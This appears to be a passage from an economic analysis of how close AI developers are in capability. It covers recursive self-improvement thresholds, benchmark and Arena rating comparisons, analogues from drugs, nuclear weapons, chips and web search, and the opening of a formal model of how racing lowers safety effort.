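Developers' use of their own models for research could become the strongest feedback loop. Korinek and Vipra expect a developer with better internal models to build its next model sooner and so pull further ahead, unless further progress becomes difficult too quickly.

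Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, work out how strong this feedback has to be. They ask when AI progress would keep speeding up even if a developer stopped adding staff and computing power, which they call self-sustaining acceleration. Their starting point is algorithmic efficiency, which doubles each time algorithmic progress halves the computing power needed. Better algorithms affect the search for further improvements directly, and they also produce more capable models, which help with the search. In simplified notation, the condition is

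*s* + *r* × *c* > 1

Suppose a 1% rise in efficiency directly changes the pace of new improvements by *s*%, after accounting for good ideas becoming harder to find. The same rise increases capability by *c*%, and each 1% of capability raises the pace by *r*%, so the total change in pace is about (*s* + *c* × *r*)%. If *s* + *c* × *r* is above 1, a 10% gain in efficiency makes further improvements arrive more than 10% faster, and the growth rate rises. If it is below 1, growth gradually slows unless the developer adds more staff or chips. Automating all AI research wouldn't guarantee acceleration, because the difficulty of finding new ideas could still grow faster than the models improve.

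To apply the condition to two developers, suppose both have the same fixed staff and computing power, share nothing, and follow the same path four months apart. The follower repeats the leader's progress four months later, so research feedback alone doesn't lengthen the time lag. But the proportional gap in their efficiency grows over time above the threshold and shrinks below it.

The lag grows if the leader also turns its lead into more chips, staff or money than the follower has at the same stage. It shrinks if the leader sells access to its model and the follower's researchers use it too. For this reason, Korinek and Vipra suggest giving outsiders quick access to the leading companies' best tools.

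Several bottlenecks could cut an acceleration short. AI may be good at improving one part of training and poor at improving another. Cunningham and colleagues consider a case with two necessary processes. If each uses half the compute and AI improves only one, overall efficiency can at most double, however good the AI becomes. A leader would then get a burst of progress that a follower could repeat later.

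Research also needs computing power for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research computing power in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. If experiments are the bottleneck, a developer with few chips gains little from having excellent AI researchers. The paper also cites estimates that algorithmic efficiency has improved by a factor of 2.5 a year for the largest training runs but only 1.5 for small ones. Better algorithms may therefore help the developers with the most computing power more than their smaller rivals, even if everyone knows the algorithms.

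*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) points out that a developer has to build a better model before it can use that model to build the next one. Capability therefore can't approach infinity by a fixed date unless the time needed to build each model rapidly approaches zero. As long as each model takes months to build, followers have time to learn from what the leader has released.

### How strong the feedback is now

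Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that acceleration becomes self-sustaining if each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score, makes research at least 15% more productive. They assume that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both tripled each year, so efficiency has grown in proportion to effort. They also estimate that the score rises by about 6.5 points each time effective computing power grows 2.7-fold.

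They estimate that productivity actually grew by about 9% per point. The score rose by 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's staff reported that using Claude made them about four times as productive, which is roughly what 9% growth per point gives over 16 points. To reach the threshold over the same period, they would have had to become about ten times as productive.

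The fourfold figure comes from a staff survey, and Cunningham and colleagues consider it very likely too high. In METR's survey, technical workers reported that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. An earlier trial by Becker and colleagues in 2025 found that AI made experienced programmers less productive.

The threshold is also uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues list a 2026 estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves tenfold each year once every stage of training is included. If that figure replaces the threefold one and all else stays the same, the threshold falls from 15% to about 7%, which is below their estimate of the actual figure. Research effort has probably also grown faster recently, which would raise the threshold again. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used for internal coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. The conclusion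 that AI progress is not yet self-sustaining seems plausible, but it depends heavily on the estimates used.

Two of the paper's authors work at METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities. In a note about the paper (METR, 2026), they call the calibration very loose and a first draft, and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

The developers' own figures show AI doing more of the development work. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. It also reported that Claude made better research decisions than human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for models released in 2025.

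According to an index Anthropic published in September, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. That figure is a share of the work, not a measure of how much faster research went. If Claude did that 26% instantly and the rest took as long as before, a project would finish about 1.35 times as fast. The gain would be smaller if people spent the time saved checking Claude's work.

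OpenAI said on 6 September that it had reached its goal of an automated research intern, a system that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct the work, and Help Net Security reported that over half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours had needed human intervention.

Willison (2026) reproduced an OpenAI chart showing that the median researcher's daily spending on AI rose from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August. Much of the increase came after late July, when Willison guesses staff first got the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. If so, OpenAI's researchers were using it several weeks before customers could. The chart doesn't show how much faster OpenAI's research became.

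In all these cases the developer measured itself, and Anthropic used its own models to produce the ratings in its index. Developers have reasons both to overstate and to understate their progress, since fast progress attracts investors but may also attract regulation.

The figures also leave out the followers, so they can't show whether AI research tools are widening the gap. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a fairly cheap survey in which research managers would estimate how much more progress they could make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. If managers at a leader and a follower answered the same questions, and reported how much each new model had sped up their work, outsiders could compare how much the two companies gain from AI.

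## How close developers are in capability

Three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, score close together at the top of public tests and often change places. Chinese developers are months behind them on most measures. Models that anyone can download look close to the leaders on older tests and far behind on newer ones.

### Ratings from user votes

Arena is a website where people ask two unnamed models a question and vote for the better answer. It turns the votes into chess-style ratings, in which only the difference between two ratings is meaningful. Under the chess formula, a model rated *D* points above another should win 1/(1 + 10^(−*D*/400)) of the votes between them, which is 54% for a 25-point lead and 76% for a 200-point lead.

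According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, OpenAI's best model led Google's by 205 points in early 2023 (1,322 to 1,117). The top four companies were about 97 points apart in the previous year's edition and 22 apart in March 2026, when Anthropic had 1,503, xAI 1,495, Google 1,494 and OpenAI 1,481. The report also places Alibaba (1,449) and DeepSeek (1,424) in the "top tier", though they were 54 and 79 points behind Anthropic.

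The gap between the best American and Chinese models narrowed and then widened a little. In February 2025, DeepSeek's R1 was 5 points behind the best American model on Arena. In March 2026, the best Chinese model was 39 points behind, which the report expresses as 2.7%. That percentage means little because Arena's chess-style rating scale has no natural zero. Adding 1,000 points to every rating would leave Arena's predictions unchanged but reduce the American lead to 1.6%. A 39-point lead is more informatively described as winning about 56% of the votes between the two models.

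The rating gap between the leader and the best Chinese model has shown no steady trend since March. IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary on a Chinese technology news site, put the best Chinese model, Kimi K3, 18 points behind the leader in early September. It reported that the gap was 39 points again by late November, after Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had raised the top rating to 1,527 and Kimi K3's rating had stayed about the same.

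Individual companies' positions changed much more. In March, Meta's rating of 1,335 was the lowest of the eight companies in Stanford's chart. In late November, its Muse Wonder model was rated 1,512, higher than any other company's best model except Google's. OpenAI and xAI were both among the top four in March but had no model in the top ten in late November. Kimi K3 led Arena's separate ranking for web page development in July, according to IT之家, but was 23rd four months later.

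Users seem to notice only some of the progress that other tests measure. In Arena's November ranking, Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February, had 1,503 points, and Claude Fable 5.2, released nine months later, had 1,502. Most people's questions may be too easy to show the difference. Developers can also tune their models to Arena. Singh and colleagues (2025), cited by Stanford HAI, argue that companies with more Arena data can use it to raise their ratings, and that privately testing several versions of a model may distort the ranking.

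### Epoch's index of test results

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many tests and leaves out user votes. For each test, Epoch AI fits an S-shaped curve that links a model's general capability to its expected score. The curve is almost flat near 0% and 100%, so the comparison depends mainly on tests where models score between those extremes. Epoch set the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150. When the index started, 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the task length that METR measures.

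GPT-4 held first place for about a year. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024, that the lead had changed 17 times by June 2026, and that models held it for a median of about seven weeks. Some of these changes happened within one company. Epoch AI's list of record-setting reasoning models starts with OpenAI's o1-mini and o1, followed by Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and then OpenAI's o3 and o3-pro. Only two of those four changes passed the lead to another company.

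Frequent changes suggest that the leads are small. The top score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, or about 2 points every seven weeks, so a typical record probably beat the previous one by about 2 points. The scores from September 2026 fit this. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, reported 166 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Eight days after Fable 5.2, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, which matched that score, according to Zvi's AI newsletter, *AI #195*.

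Among models from spring 2026, GPT-5.5 Pro scored 159 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), with a plausible range of 156 to 167, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 157 (154 to 165). A difference this small is within the margin of error. Epoch also recalculates old scores as new results come in, and it has changed its statistical method. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) presents the new method as a way to estimate uncertainty better. A change of a point or two between editions is therefore weak evidence that the gap between developers has changed.

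Models with similar total scores can also have different strengths. Astra scored a record 170 in mathematics, but in software engineering it scored 164, below Fable 5.1's 167.

DeLong, in *Paul Kedrosky Presents Us with the ECI*, considers a claim that the top model's edge over the rest on this index has shrunk from 26% to 6%. If so, he argues, AI is no longer a winner-take-all business. These percentages have the same fault as Stanford's, since Epoch chose the index's scale arbitrarily. Suppose the leader had 126 points, GPT-4's score, when its edge was 26%, and 166 points when it was 6%. Its edge would then have fallen from 26 points to about 9. That is a large fall, but at the recent pace of progress, the remaining gap would still put the other models more than half a year behind.

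### Chinese and open-weight models

Epoch AI found that every model that led its index from 2023 onwards was American, and that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of 4 to 14 months. Its data appear to end in December 2025. Stanford HAI, however, writes that American and Chinese models have traded the lead several times since early 2025. The two disagree mostly because they use different measures. Stanford uses Arena's user ratings, and a Chinese model can match an American one there while solving fewer hard problems. Even on Arena, R1 was slightly behind in Stanford's own figures for February 2025.

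Open-weight models nearly caught up with the best closed models on Arena, then fell further behind. They trailed by 174 points in May 2023, 7 in August 2024 and 49 in March 2026. On Epoch AI's index, they have lagged by four months since January 2026. Epoch AI says this lag amounts to 8 points on average, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. By the rule of thumb from the index's launch, a model 8 points ahead can complete tasks about three times as long.

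At 14 points a year, a developer would need about seven months to gain 8 points, not four. The two figures are consistent only if the frontier has moved faster in 2026, which it probably has. The top score rose from 154 in December 2025 to 174 in November 2026, although changes in the index may account for part of that rise. At that pace, gaining 8 points takes between four and five months.

Chinese and open-weight models overlap less than they used to. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists Alibaba's new Qwen4-Max as closed, and in late October Moonshot had not yet released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro. Comparisons that treat the best Chinese model as open will therefore make open-weight models look closer to the frontier than they are.

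Epoch sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models tune them more aggressively to well-known tests. If so, Epoch's index understates how far these developers trail the leaders. A company that changed its tests provides the best check on this.

### What happened when the tests changed

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, publishes an Intelligence Index on a scale up to 100. In September 2026 it dropped GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, because the best models were close to the maximum score, and gave more weight to tests whose questions or answers developers can't see. On 27 October it raised the share of these tests again, to 60% of the index.

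The best open-weight model was 3 points behind the leader in the old version and 12 points behind in the new one (Artificial Analysis, 2026). In the new version, that model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot had not yet released. The best models with released weights, from DeepSeek and Z.ai, scored 32, which was 26 points behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 4 points behind its small model, Claude Haiku 5.5.

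| Test | Best closed model | Best open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific research tasks on a computer (Terminal-Bench-Science) | 63% | 34% |
| Expert reasoning and knowledge (HLE-Diamond) | 68% | 37% |
| Research-level physics (CritPt v2, hard subset) | 72% | 45% |
| Coding changes that a project would accept (FrontierCode 2.0) | 46% | 28% |

The table counts Kimi K3.1 Pro as open-weight. If only models with released weights are included, the best open-weight score on the scientific research tasks drops from 34% to 13%.

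The new tests are harder than the old ones, and harder tests spread models out even when no developer has trained for the old ones. Open-weight developers may also have been training for the old tests, which would explain part of the difference. The gap also depends on which questions are counted. The physics test started with 70 questions, but the index leaves out 30 that seven frontier models solved in all five attempts. On the remaining 40, GPT-6 Astra leads Kimi K3.1 Pro by 27 percentage points. If both models would also solve the other 30, Astra's lead on the full 70 would be only about 15 points. The larger figure describes the difference on problems at the edge of what AI can do, and the smaller one describes it on a broader mix.

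The leaders also differ more on some hard tests than in their total scores. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games whose rules a model has to work out, ARC Prize recorded 30.16% for Claude Opus 5 in July and 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra in September, both in its standard set-up. Some of that difference comes from progress between the two dates, so it isn't the gap between Anthropic and OpenAI on any one day.

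However, no developer is ahead on everything. In the October results, six models from five companies each led at least one of the index's nine tests, and Kimi K3.1 Pro led one, Terminal-Bench 4.0. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first overall on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, law and biology, but reports that it was poor at software engineering.

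Older tests hide differences like these. Stanford HAI reports that on some tests of tax, finance and legal work, the top 15 models are as little as 3 percentage points apart. Bad questions also hide differences. One review found that up to 42% of the questions in a widely used test were invalid, and when the answer key is wrong, a better model gets no credit for answering correctly.

### Release dates and settings

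Rankings also change from week to week. On 27 October, Google's best model was 8 points behind the leader on the Artificial Analysis index. Gemini 4 Carbon then took first place with 59 points, one more than Claude Opus 5.5, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026). PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Claude Fable 5.2 overtook it with 65. By 17 November, Google was third, also behind GPT-6.2 Astra (Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026)). Google went from 8 points behind to first to 5 behind in three weeks, most likely without a comparable change in its research, so an average over several months is a better guide to a company's position than any single ranking.

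Most developers let customers choose how long a model works on a task, and this choice can change a model's score by more than the gap between the leading companies. Claude Opus 5.5 scores 35 at its lowest setting and 58 at its highest, which costs ten times as much per task. Zvi points out in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that Claude Fable 5.2 loses its lead over GPT-6.2 Astra when Fable is set one step below its maximum, where the two tie at 62. He also found that most early users disliked Astra because it often misjudged what they wanted, which the scores don't show.

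The best models may not appear in any of these rankings. Anthropic sells Claude Mythos 5.2 only to organisations it has verified, and OpenAI limits GPT-6 Cyber to approved security customers. Both models are publicly known, but developers also have models they use only internally, which outsiders can't compare. OpenAI's staff probably had GPT-6 Astra weeks before customers did. Scores on Epoch's index rise 14 points a year, so a company that holds a model back for three months looks 3.5 points weaker than it is, which is more than the gap between the leading companies' scores in September. If the companies hold their models back for similar periods, the errors mostly cancel out, but nobody outside the companies knows whether they do.

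### The top three and the rest

How far developers have converged depends on how many of them the comparison includes.

| Measure | First to third company | Others, behind the leader |
|---|---|---|
| Arena, March 2026 | 9 points (Anthropic, xAI, Google) | Alibaba 54, Mistral 87, Meta 168 |
| Arena, late November 2026 | 20 points (Google, Meta, Anthropic) | Moonshot 39 |
| Epoch's index, models from spring 2026 | 3 points (OpenAI, Google, Anthropic) | Meta 4, Moonshot 8, Z.ai 9 |
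| Artificial Analysis index, November 2026 | 5 points (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google) | Meta 15, Moonshot 19, DeepSeek 33 |

The points are not comparable between rows, and in the last row the scores for Moonshot and DeepSeek date from late October.

The first three companies are close on every measure. The wider group is only moderately spread out on Epoch's index but very spread out on the Artificial Analysis index, where DeepSeek scores about half as high as the leader. Rankings of the top ten models can make the wider group look closer than it is. Arena's top ten in late November were within 26 points of one another, but all ten came from Google, Meta and Anthropic.

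The gap between the top companies can also shrink simply because there are more companies. If companies' ratings fall at random, evenly spread over a range of 200 points, the first and fourth of five companies are 100 points apart on average. With twenty companies, they are 29 points apart, even though the ratings as a whole are just as spread out. More companies build capable models now than in 2023, so new entrants such as xAI may account for some of the drop from 97 points to 22 among Arena's top four. They can't account for all of it, because OpenAI and Google, which Arena has rated since 2023, went from 205 points apart to 13 in March 2026.

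Companies that fall behind tend to disappear from these comparisons. Inflection, for example, is in none of the recent tables. Mistral's Mixtral helped narrow the open-weight gap after 2023, but in March 2026 the company was 87 points behind the leader. Comparing only the top four companies of each year hides these declines. A company can also return, as Meta did, at least if it can afford to keep trying.

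The evidence therefore supports convergence among a few rich American companies since 2023. It is mixed for the field as a whole, and the newest tests point to wider gaps than the older ones did. Both observations are consistent with a market where many developers can reproduce earlier results but few can afford to produce the next advances.

For some dangers, a developer's level of capability matters more than its distance from the leader. GLM-5.3, Z.ai's open-weight model, is among the models with about half the leader's score on the Artificial Analysis index. Epoch's researchers had it try to break into the Firefox browser by studying security fixes that had not yet reached users. Bogaart and colleagues report that the model built working attacks on six versions for about $1,000 each.

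## Capability gaps in other industries

Economists have studied for decades how long competitors take to follow a new product with their own. In most of the industries they examined, the delay was short or getting shorter. In some others, including advanced chips and web search, most rivals gave up or stayed far behind.

### How soon competitors arrive

Agarwal and Gort (2001), in *First-Mover Advantage and the Speed of Competitive Entry, 1887-1986*, measured how long the first seller of a new product had the American market to itself. Across 46 major innovations, the average time alone fell from almost 33 years around 1900 to 3.4 years for products introduced between 1967 and 1986. They think this happened mainly because knowledge and skills came to move more easily between firms, which reduced the first seller's cost advantage, and partly because markets grew.

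The study covers forty-six products over a century, or about nine for every twenty years, so its averages are rough. It also counts a competitor as soon as it starts selling, even if its product is much worse, so the study is better evidence of how long a firm stays alone in a market than of capability gaps. A later review, *First-mover/pioneer strategies* (2012), also reports that competitors now respond faster, but notes that studies differ on who counts as first.

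DiMasi and Paquette (2004), in *The Economics of Follow-on Drug Research and Development*, identified 72 classes of drugs, each a group of similar drugs for the same illness, whose first member won American approval between 1960 and 1998. By 2003, another 235 drugs had joined these classes. The average gap between the first and second drugs in a class was 8.2 years when the first came out in the 1970s, and 1.8 years when it came out between 1995 and 1998. The 1970s average leaves out two classes with gaps of about twenty years, and would be 10.5 years with them. Zantac followed the ulcer drug Tagamet after nearly six years, in 1983, and Vioxx followed the painkiller Celebrex after less than five months, in 1999.

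By the 1990s, most of the later drugs were already in development when the first one won approval, so faster copying was not the main cause.

| First drug in the class approved in | Later drugs already tested in humans by then | Later drugs already in final-stage trials by then |
|---|---|---|
| 1970s | 27% | 13% |
| 1985–1989 | 67% | 39% |
| 1995–1998 | 96% | 67% |

DiMasi and Paquette conclude that drug companies were racing one another rather than imitating a proven success. For example, the antibiotics Biaxin and Zithromax won approval one day apart in 1991. Similarly, a short gap between AI releases doesn't establish that one developer copied another. DeepSeek's R1 came four months after OpenAI's o1, which could mean that DeepSeek copied quickly or was already working on the same idea.

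The drug figures overstate how quickly followers arrive, because the sample includes only classes in which a second drug arrived. Among drugs approved between 1995 and 1998 that still had no close competitor, DiMasi and Paquette found only five for which anyone was testing a similar drug. Some innovators apparently never face a competitor, often because the market is too small for two drugs.

### What copying costs

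In 1981 Edwin Mansfield, Mark Schwartz and Samuel Wagner published the first measurements of what it costs to imitate a product legally. Mansfield writes in *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation* that they collected data on 48 new products from large chemical, drug, electronics and machinery firms in the north-eastern United States. Competitors had already imitated 34 of the products, and the innovating firms estimated what imitating the other 14 would take.

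On average, imitating a product cost 65% as much as developing it and took 70% as long, but both figures varied widely. For about half of the products, imitation took either less than 40% of the original development time or more than 100% of it. For one product in seven, imitation cost at least as much as the original development. In many of those cases, the innovator had know-how from related products that outsiders couldn't easily get.

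Patents gave limited protection against imitation. Competitors imitated 60% of the successful patented products within four years, and a patent typically raised the cost of imitation by only 11%, though by about 30% for prescription drugs. For two unpatented products, a patent would have made imitation cheaper, because the firm would have had to disclose its secrets. The same logic applies to OpenAI's silence about how it built o1.

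The time ratio matters more when the leader keeps releasing new models. Suppose a leader releases one every 12 months and a follower starts copying each on the day of release. If copying takes 70% of that time, or 8.4 months, the follower is a generation behind for 8.4 months and level for the other 3.6. If copying takes 110% of that time, or 13.2 months, the follower is never level. If it must also finish one copy before starting the next, its lag grows by 1.2 months with every generation unless it skips one.

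A follower can narrow the gap by starting before the release. In a study of 100 American firms, Mansfield found that competitors generally learn of a decision to develop something within about 12 to 18 months, and how a new product or process works within about a year. A competitor that starts 18 months after the leader and works at the same speed finishes 18 months later, however long the project takes. Using this knowledge can take longer. *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?* traces the spread of ideas through citations and puts the most common lag between firms at 3.3 years for science and 4.8 years for technology. Citations probably overstate the delay, since a firm may use an idea long before it publishes anything that cites it.

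Open-weight AI models have recently trailed the best closed ones by about four months, which is less time than the firms Mansfield studied needed to learn how a rival's product worked. Either knowledge spreads much faster in AI, or the followers discover a lot independently.

Industries where copying is cheap also tend to be less concentrated, meaning that a few firms don't make most of the sales. Mansfield (1984), in *R&D and Innovation*, calls this relationship surprisingly close, though the data are limited. He also asked 24 firms about more than 65 innovations of the previous half-century. In chemicals and petroleum, most new production processes raised the smallest size at which a plant could run efficiently. In steel about half did, and few had the opposite effect. New processes thus tended to favour size. New products often gave smaller firms a chance to compete, since fewer than half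 of them increased the market share of the four largest firms, and the proportion was especially low in drugs.

### Soviet nuclear weapons

The United States tested the first nuclear weapon in July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its first in August 1949. Soviet scientists had help from spies, above all the physicist Klaus Fuchs, who worked on the American bomb at Los Alamos. The first Soviet bomb was a close copy of the American plutonium design. The American government also published an official history of the project in August 1945, the Smyth Report, from which any reader could learn which methods of producing fissile material had worked.

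The historian David Holloway estimates that espionage saved the Soviet Union one or two years in building an atomic bomb. By that estimate, it would have lagged the United States by five or six years instead of four without espionage, so stealing the design shortened the lag by only a fifth to a third. The main bottleneck was uranium, which espionage could not supply. The Soviet Union began its all-out effort in August 1945 and needed four years, whereas the American project had taken about three. In Mansfield's terms, imitation took longer than innovation, even with the stolen design.

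After copying an American bomb, Soviet scientists designed their own, which they tested in 1951. It was lighter than the copy and about twice as powerful. They tested their first two-stage hydrogen bomb in 1955, three years after the Americans tested theirs.

The Soviet Union could build nuclear weapons comparable to those of the United States long before it had as many. When it tested its first bomb, the United States had well over a hundred. A developer with a comparable AI model but few chips to run it on is in a similar position. The bomb was also an unusual case because the Soviet government would pay almost any price to catch up and didn't need customers. A company that falls behind in an expensive race has to persuade investors to keep funding it.

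### Advanced chips

In the early 2000s, more than twenty companies made chips with the most advanced production technology. Since the late 2010s, only TSMC of Taiwan, Samsung of South Korea and Intel of the United States have stayed at or near the leading edge. Each generation packs smaller components onto a chip, which takes new machines and years of learning how to produce chips without defects.

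The cost of a leading chip factory rose from around $3 billion in the early 2000s to $15 billion or more by the end of the 2010s, while worldwide chip sales little more than tripled between 2001 and 2018. Fewer companies could therefore sell enough chips to pay for the next factory. Most of the others settled for older technology, which still sells well. GlobalFoundries, one of the last to drop out, stopped developing its next generation of chip technology in 2018.

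Staff did move between these companies. Liang Mong-song, a senior TSMC engineer, left in 2009 and later worked for Samsung and then the Chinese manufacturer SMIC. TSMC sued him over trade secrets. His career suggests that know-how can pass between firms even in chipmaking, but only firms that already had billions of dollars' worth of equipment could use it.

The lead in an industry can change hands even as the number of competitors falls, as happened in chip manufacturing. Intel was ahead for decades, but one generation of its manufacturing technology was years late, and TSMC overtook it in about 2018.

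TSMC makes chips for any company that pays, which has preserved competition among chip designers. AMD gave up its factories in 2009, and ten years later it was selling processors made by TSMC that competed well with Intel's. AI could split in a similar way, with a few companies training the largest models and many others building comparable products on top of them. In that case the products would converge, but the companies selling them would all depend on a few suppliers.

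### Industry shakeouts

The chip industry went through a shakeout, a period in which many firms leave while the market keeps growing. In 1982 Michael Gort and Steven Klepper traced the number of producers of 46 new products and described five stages. At first there are only one or a few producers. Then many enter, and after that entries and exits roughly balance. In the fourth stage far more firms leave than enter, and in the fifth the number of producers stabilizes. The United States had about 270 car makers in 1909 and nine in 1941, although Americans were buying many more cars by then.

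Klepper later attributed shakeouts to the advantage large firms have in improving production. If a change to a factory costs $50,000 to develop and saves $1 per car, a firm that makes 100,000 cars a year recovers the cost in six months, while a firm that makes 5,000 needs ten years. The large firm therefore makes more such changes, its costs fall, and prices fall with them. Eventually, small firms and latecomers can't cover their costs, so they leave the industry.

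A shakeout makes the remaining firms look more alike even if none of them has caught up with another. If ten firms' products score 10, 20, 30 and so on up to 100, the gap between the best and the worst is 90 points. If the seven weakest firms then close, the gap falls to 20 points, although the remaining products haven't changed. A study of only the survivors would show strong convergence and leave out the fact that most of the firms had failed.

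A similar shakeout could happen in AI, where Inflection has already dropped out of the comparisons. So far, new developers have kept arriving, which resembles the second stage more than the fourth. A narrow gap between the top companies therefore doesn't rule out a later shakeout, just as it didn't for car makers in 1909.

Entering early usually helps a firm survive. Ederington and Goetz (2018) cite Klepper and Kenneth Simons, among others, for the finding that early entrants tend to be larger, more productive and longer-lived. But they also list several studies in which newer entrants survive better, especially in industries that depend heavily on technology. xAI's quick rise shows that an AI developer can also start late and do well, at least for a time.

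### Web search

Google's competitors in web search stayed far behind, even though they did not need a chip factory and could see Google's results by typing in a query. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled in *United States v. Google* that the company had illegally maintained a monopoly. He found that Google had handled about 89% of general searches in the United States in 2020, and about 95% of those on phones.

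He found a feedback loop in Google's search business. Google records what people search for and which results they click on, and uses this to improve its ranking. Better results attract more users, whose searches bring in advertising revenue. Google spent part of that revenue, more than $26 billion in 2021, on being the default search engine in browsers and on phones, which brought in more searches.

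Google received nine times as many searches a day as all its rivals combined. The difference mattered most for rare searches, because a search engine has no clicks to learn from when nobody has used it to search for a phrase before. In a sample of 3.7 million different search phrases from Google and Microsoft's Bing, 93% appeared only on Google and about 5% only on Bing. The argument that data can favour a lagging firm relies on the returns to additional data diminishing quickly, and these figures are a reason to doubt that they always do.

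Copying results did not close the gap between Bing and Google. In late 2010, Google planted false results for about a hundred nonsense searches. Bing returned a few of those results, and in February 2011 Google accused it of copying. Microsoft replied that Bing learned from what its users clicked on, and that this was one signal among many. If that was copying, it covered only the searches that Bing could observe.

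Google's monopoly depended on money and habit as well as data, so the case doesn't show that data alone can create one. Mehta accepted that Google had built the best search engine, but he objected to the contracts that made it the default. *Customer Capital and Dynamic Barriers to Entry* (2026), a theoretical paper, explains how customers' reluctance to switch can protect a leader. A newcomer has to pay the full fixed costs from the start but wins customers only slowly, so the leader can earn high profits for years without attracting a challenger.

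Courts can weaken such a loop. In September 2025 Mehta ordered Google to share some of its search index and user data with qualified competitors and barred exclusive contracts for its search engine. He refused to make Google sell its browser, Chrome, partly because AI chatbots had begun to compete with search.

### How far AI resembles these industries

These studies and cases suggest five features that affect whether followers catch up.

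| Feature | Evidence from other industries | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Copying is cheap | Less concentration in Mansfield's industries | Largely true, through distillation and open-weight models |
| Skilled staff and knowledge move easily | Shorter waits for competitors | Largely true, despite growing secrecy |
| The target stays still | The first atomic bomb; many drug classes | Mostly false, since new models appear every few months |
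| Fixed costs rise faster than sales | Most chip makers left the leading edge | Costs are rising fast; future sales are uncertain |
| Use improves the product | Google's lead in search | Probably modest for user data, uncertain for AI-assisted research |

AI has the first two features, which favour catch-up, and may come to have the last two, which favour dominance. The evidence for the five features is uneven. Mansfield tested the link between cheap copying and concentration across industries. The evidence on fixed costs and on feedback from use comes mainly from single cases, where it is easy to explain an outcome after the fact.

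AI products also reveal more about how to reproduce them than products do in the two cases of dominance, chips and search. A competitor that takes apart a TSMC chip can see how its parts are arranged but learns little about how to manufacture it. A language model's answers can serve directly as training data for another model, so any customer could use them to copy it. Search results reveal more than a chip does, but a list of links contains much less of the skill behind it than a worked solution to a programming problem. In this respect, catching up should be easier in AI than in chips or search.

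Feedback through research, in which a product helps to develop its successor, could make it harder for AI competitors to catch up. Chips help engineers design better chips, but any competitor can buy them. An AI developer can keep its best model to itself and use it to build the next one, and none of the industries in these studies has a close precedent for this. If such feedback becomes strong, the long decline in the time competitors take to enter a market will be a poor guide to AI.

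## How a race lowers safety effort

Askell and colleagues noted that the further ahead a developer is, the less reason it has to trade safety for speed. This is the main argument that near-equal capability leads to low safety. Several formal models show when the argument holds, and one experiment has tested something similar with people.

### Two teams and one prize

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the simplest of these models. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* builds powerful AI first. Its AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster, whatever safety levels the other teams chose.

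A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds and 1 − *e* if a rival's does, where *e* is enmity, or how much the team minds losing. Everyone gets 0 if there is a disaster. A team doesn't care who wins when *e* = 0, and a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster when *e* = 1.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and one has a lead of *D*. If the leader's safety is *s*, its rival has two options:

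- It can let the leader win. It then gets 1 − *e* with probability *s*, which is worth *s*(1 − *e*).
- It can undercut the leader. To win, it needs a safety level just below *s* − *D*, so it gets almost *s* − *D*.

The rival gains by undercutting the leader if *s* − *D* is greater than *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* > *D*/*e*. The leader can therefore be as safe as *D*/*e*, up to a maximum of 1, without giving its rival a reason to undercut it. Being less safe than that would only make a disaster more likely, because the leader would win anyway.

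With a lead of 0.1 and an enmity of 0.5, the winner's safety is 0.2, so the chance of disaster is 80%. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.3, the rival would get 0.15 by letting it win and almost 0.2 by undercutting it. The leader would then have to cut its own safety to stay ahead, and both teams would keep cutting until the leader reached 0.2, where the rival gets 0.1 either way and stops. If both teams had taken full precautions, the leader would still have won, getting 1 instead of 0.2, and its rival would have got 0.5 instead of 0.1.

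The next table keeps enmity at 0.5 and shrinks the lead.

| Lead | Winner's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 or more | 1 | 0% |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 80% |
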